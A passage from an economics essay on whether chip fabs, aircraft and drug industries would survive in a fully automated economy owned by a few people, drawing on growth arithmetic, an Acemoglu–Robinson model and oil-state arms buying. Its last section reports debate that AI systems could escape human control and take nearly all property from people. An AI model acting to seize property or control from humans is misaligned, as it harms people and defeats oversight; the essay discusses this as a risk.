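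With a million owners, nobody could build a fab alone, and most would hold shares in companies that compete with one another. Restraint could then break down without anyone cheating. On the same assumptions, if 1% of owners reinvested everything and the rest reinvested half, the 1% would own half the economy after about 16 years. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to pass to those who save most through a slower version of this process. A law could prevent it if one government ruled all the owners, but if there were two governments, each would have to worry about the other's industry.

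A larger class would also want a wider range of products, including drugs for rarer diseases.

### Luxuries without large fixed costs

Owners might lose interest in advanced products because they prefer simpler ones. Thompson suggests that people once built intricate cathedrals because labour was cheap, and that AI could make such work affordable again by lowering the value of human labour elsewhere. In the hard case, human labour would be very cheap.

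But wages paid to craftsmen would bring back customers. If each of the 10,000 owners spent half her income on human work at $10,000 per worker per year, they would employ 500 million people. Those people would have $5 trillion a year to spend, and many would want phones and medicines. A strong taste for handmade things would recreate a mass market, and the economy would no longer be the hard case.

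Demand for luxuries made by robots would do less to sustain advanced industry. A general-purpose robot can carve a staircase one week and sew a coat the next, without a separate factory for either. An owner who bought these goods would help pay for robots and their chips, but not for a new aircraft or drug. Industry might then shrink to a modest base of machines that use old technology to make a great variety of beautiful things.

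### Rulers who kept railways out

Some rulers have gone further and opposed industry because it threatened them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, model a ruler who must decide whether to allow a new technology. It multiplies output, and therefore tax revenue, by α. It also disrupts society, which can weaken the ruler's advantage over possible replacements. This advantage is μ if the ruler allows the technology and γμ if he blocks it, but citizens hold the lost growth against a ruler who blocks. His chances of keeping power are

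with the technology = 0.5 + μ

without it = 0.5 + γμ − (α − 1)

with a maximum of 1. He allows the technology if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second. For illustration, suppose α is 1.1 and γ is 2.1:

| Ruler's advantage, μ | Chance of keeping power with the technology | Chance without it | Value of allowing it | Value of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 52% | 44% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
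| 0.20 | 70% | 82% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Only the ruler with a moderate advantage blocks the technology. A weak ruler has to keep his citizens satisfied, and a very secure one isn't threatened by change. Blocking becomes more attractive when power brings income that doesn't grow with technology, such as rents from land, and less attractive when there is a foreign threat. If the ruler with a moderate advantage has a 55% chance of avoiding conquest with the technology and 50% without it, allowing it becomes worth 0.42 to him and blocking it 0.41, so he allows it.

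Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain and Germany industrialised in the nineteenth century while Austria-Hungary and Russia lagged. Emperor Francis I of Austria is said to have rejected a plan for a railway "lest the revolution might come into the country". Count Kankrin, the Russian finance minister, complained that railways encouraged pointless travel and a restless spirit. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, its government changed its mind about railways, and the network grew from about 650 miles to about 14,000 by 1880.

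Historians dispute parts of this account. Nefedov (2021), in *On the formation of the phenomenon of the economic lag of Russia*, finds that Tsar Nicholas I wanted railways for military reasons and that his ministers resisted mainly because water transport looked cheaper. They also blocked private railway companies to keep the capital in state banks available for the government's ambitions abroad. Russia also had railways before the war. The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age* (2025), a review of a book by the historian Richard Haywood, describes a 400-mile line from the same reign as one of the most advanced in the world. Wegner (2014), in *Defensive Modernization*, points out that Prussia and Austria had similar political systems in the early nineteenth century but took different economic paths. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains economic policy by political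 power.

Even if the theory is right about Francis, an owner class would share his fear only partly. Railways and factories brought workers together in cities and enriched businessmen outside the aristocracy. Automated factories employ nobody and already belong to the owners. Owners might instead fear one another's industry, or advanced technology in the hands of everyone else. They could keep chips and robots from everyone else without closing the factories.

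### What oil states buy

Binder warns that full automation could make every state like a petrostate, whose rulers live on oil income and so have little need for their people's taxes. Oil states are the closest existing example of an economy run for owners, although their oil money comes from ordinary drivers in other countries and Gulf rulers share much of it with their citizens.

These rulers do want advanced technology, especially weapons. In 2021–25, Saudi Arabia took 6.8% of the world's arms imports, Qatar 6.4% and Kuwait 2.8% (Global Issues, *Global Arms Flow Jump Nearly 10 per cent as European Demand Soars*, 2026), and the United Arab Emirates took 2.7% (The National, 2026). Together, these four countries took almost 19% of the total, with less than 1% of the world's people. Saudi Arabia set aside $72.5 billion for defence in 2025 (International Trade Administration, *Saudi Arabia Country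 Commercial Guide*), though a Saudi official put the figure at $78 billion, or 7.1% of GDP (Di Felice, *Saudi Arabia's 2025 defense budget reaches a new record*, 2025).

They have mostly bought this technology instead of making it. The Saudi military industries authority, GAMI, says 27.3% of the country's military spending went to local industry by the end of 2025, up from 24.9% a year earlier. The goal is more than 50% by 2030, but at the 2025 pace Saudi Arabia would not reach 50% until about 2035.

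Abu Dhabi's government owned GlobalFoundries when the company gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018. The emirate's investment funds held hundreds of billions of dollars, so it could have covered the cost of continuing. It chose not to, presumably because it could buy such chips from TSMC. Dubai's government airline, Emirates, bought 123 of the 251 A380s that Airbus sold, but the aircraft still wasn't profitable for Airbus. Emirates could use that many only because it had millions of passengers.

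Iran is an oil state that does make many of its own weapons, after decades of embargoes. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, ranks Iran 25th among arms exporters, with 0.3% of the world total. Russia bought 73% of Iran's arms exports. Iran shows that rulers may start making what they can no longer buy, though its drones, like North Korea's missiles, contain many foreign electronic parts.

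Oil states are therefore better evidence of what such rulers want than of how they would get it. An owner class that ran the whole world would have no foreign suppliers, so it could get advanced products only by funding the industries that make them. If it wanted fighter jets as much as Gulf rulers do, it would have to keep making engines. But it might let an industry close, as Abu Dhabi did, and then have no outside supplier like TSMC to buy from instead.

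### Whether owners would still own anything

These motives matter only if owners control what they own. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet remains under human control and the property laws of 2025. He considers it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If people kept control, he expects abundance would change how they think about property.

Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusions about inequality follow from their premises, but he objects to their unstated assumptions that people would keep most of the capital and go on making sensible decisions about it when AI systems can outthink them. He argues that the best returns would go to whichever AI systems had instructions to pursue them. In his view, AI systems would end up with nearly all property if they could own it, and would find it hard to do business if they couldn't. He quotes the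 AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

Guive Assadi sees property rights as part of the solution and suggests granting them to AI systems to give those systems a stake in the legal order. Zvi replies that AI systems could respect each other's property while taking people's, as groups with power have often done to groups without it. Albrecht defends the economists' approach more modestly, saying he has no good intuition for what will happen in a thousand years across galaxies, so it seems reasonable to build from the basics.

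That is a fair defence of the method, but it barely addresses control. Still, the hard case is worth studying if advanced industry outlasts even a few rounds of investment, and assuming a few decades of secure ownership is a much weaker assumption than assuming ownership of galaxies. One of Zvi's readers thought that ownership might not be secure even for that long, because people with no stake in the economy stop respecting property. Under full automation, though, the owners could also use their robots to protect their property.

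If AI systems took over the factories, they would need chips as much as the owners did, so the industry might continue without the owners. The owners' fear of losing control could do more damage before then by discouraging investment. TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a process and bring it to full output. If owners saw a 10% chance each year of losing their property, they would put their chance of still owning a new plant after seven years at only 48%, so they would want about twice the return before paying for it.

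Owners might also want to keep their AI systems weak enough to control, and one way would be to limit computing power. That would give them a reason to stop developing leading-edge chips while still running the fabs that make existing ones.
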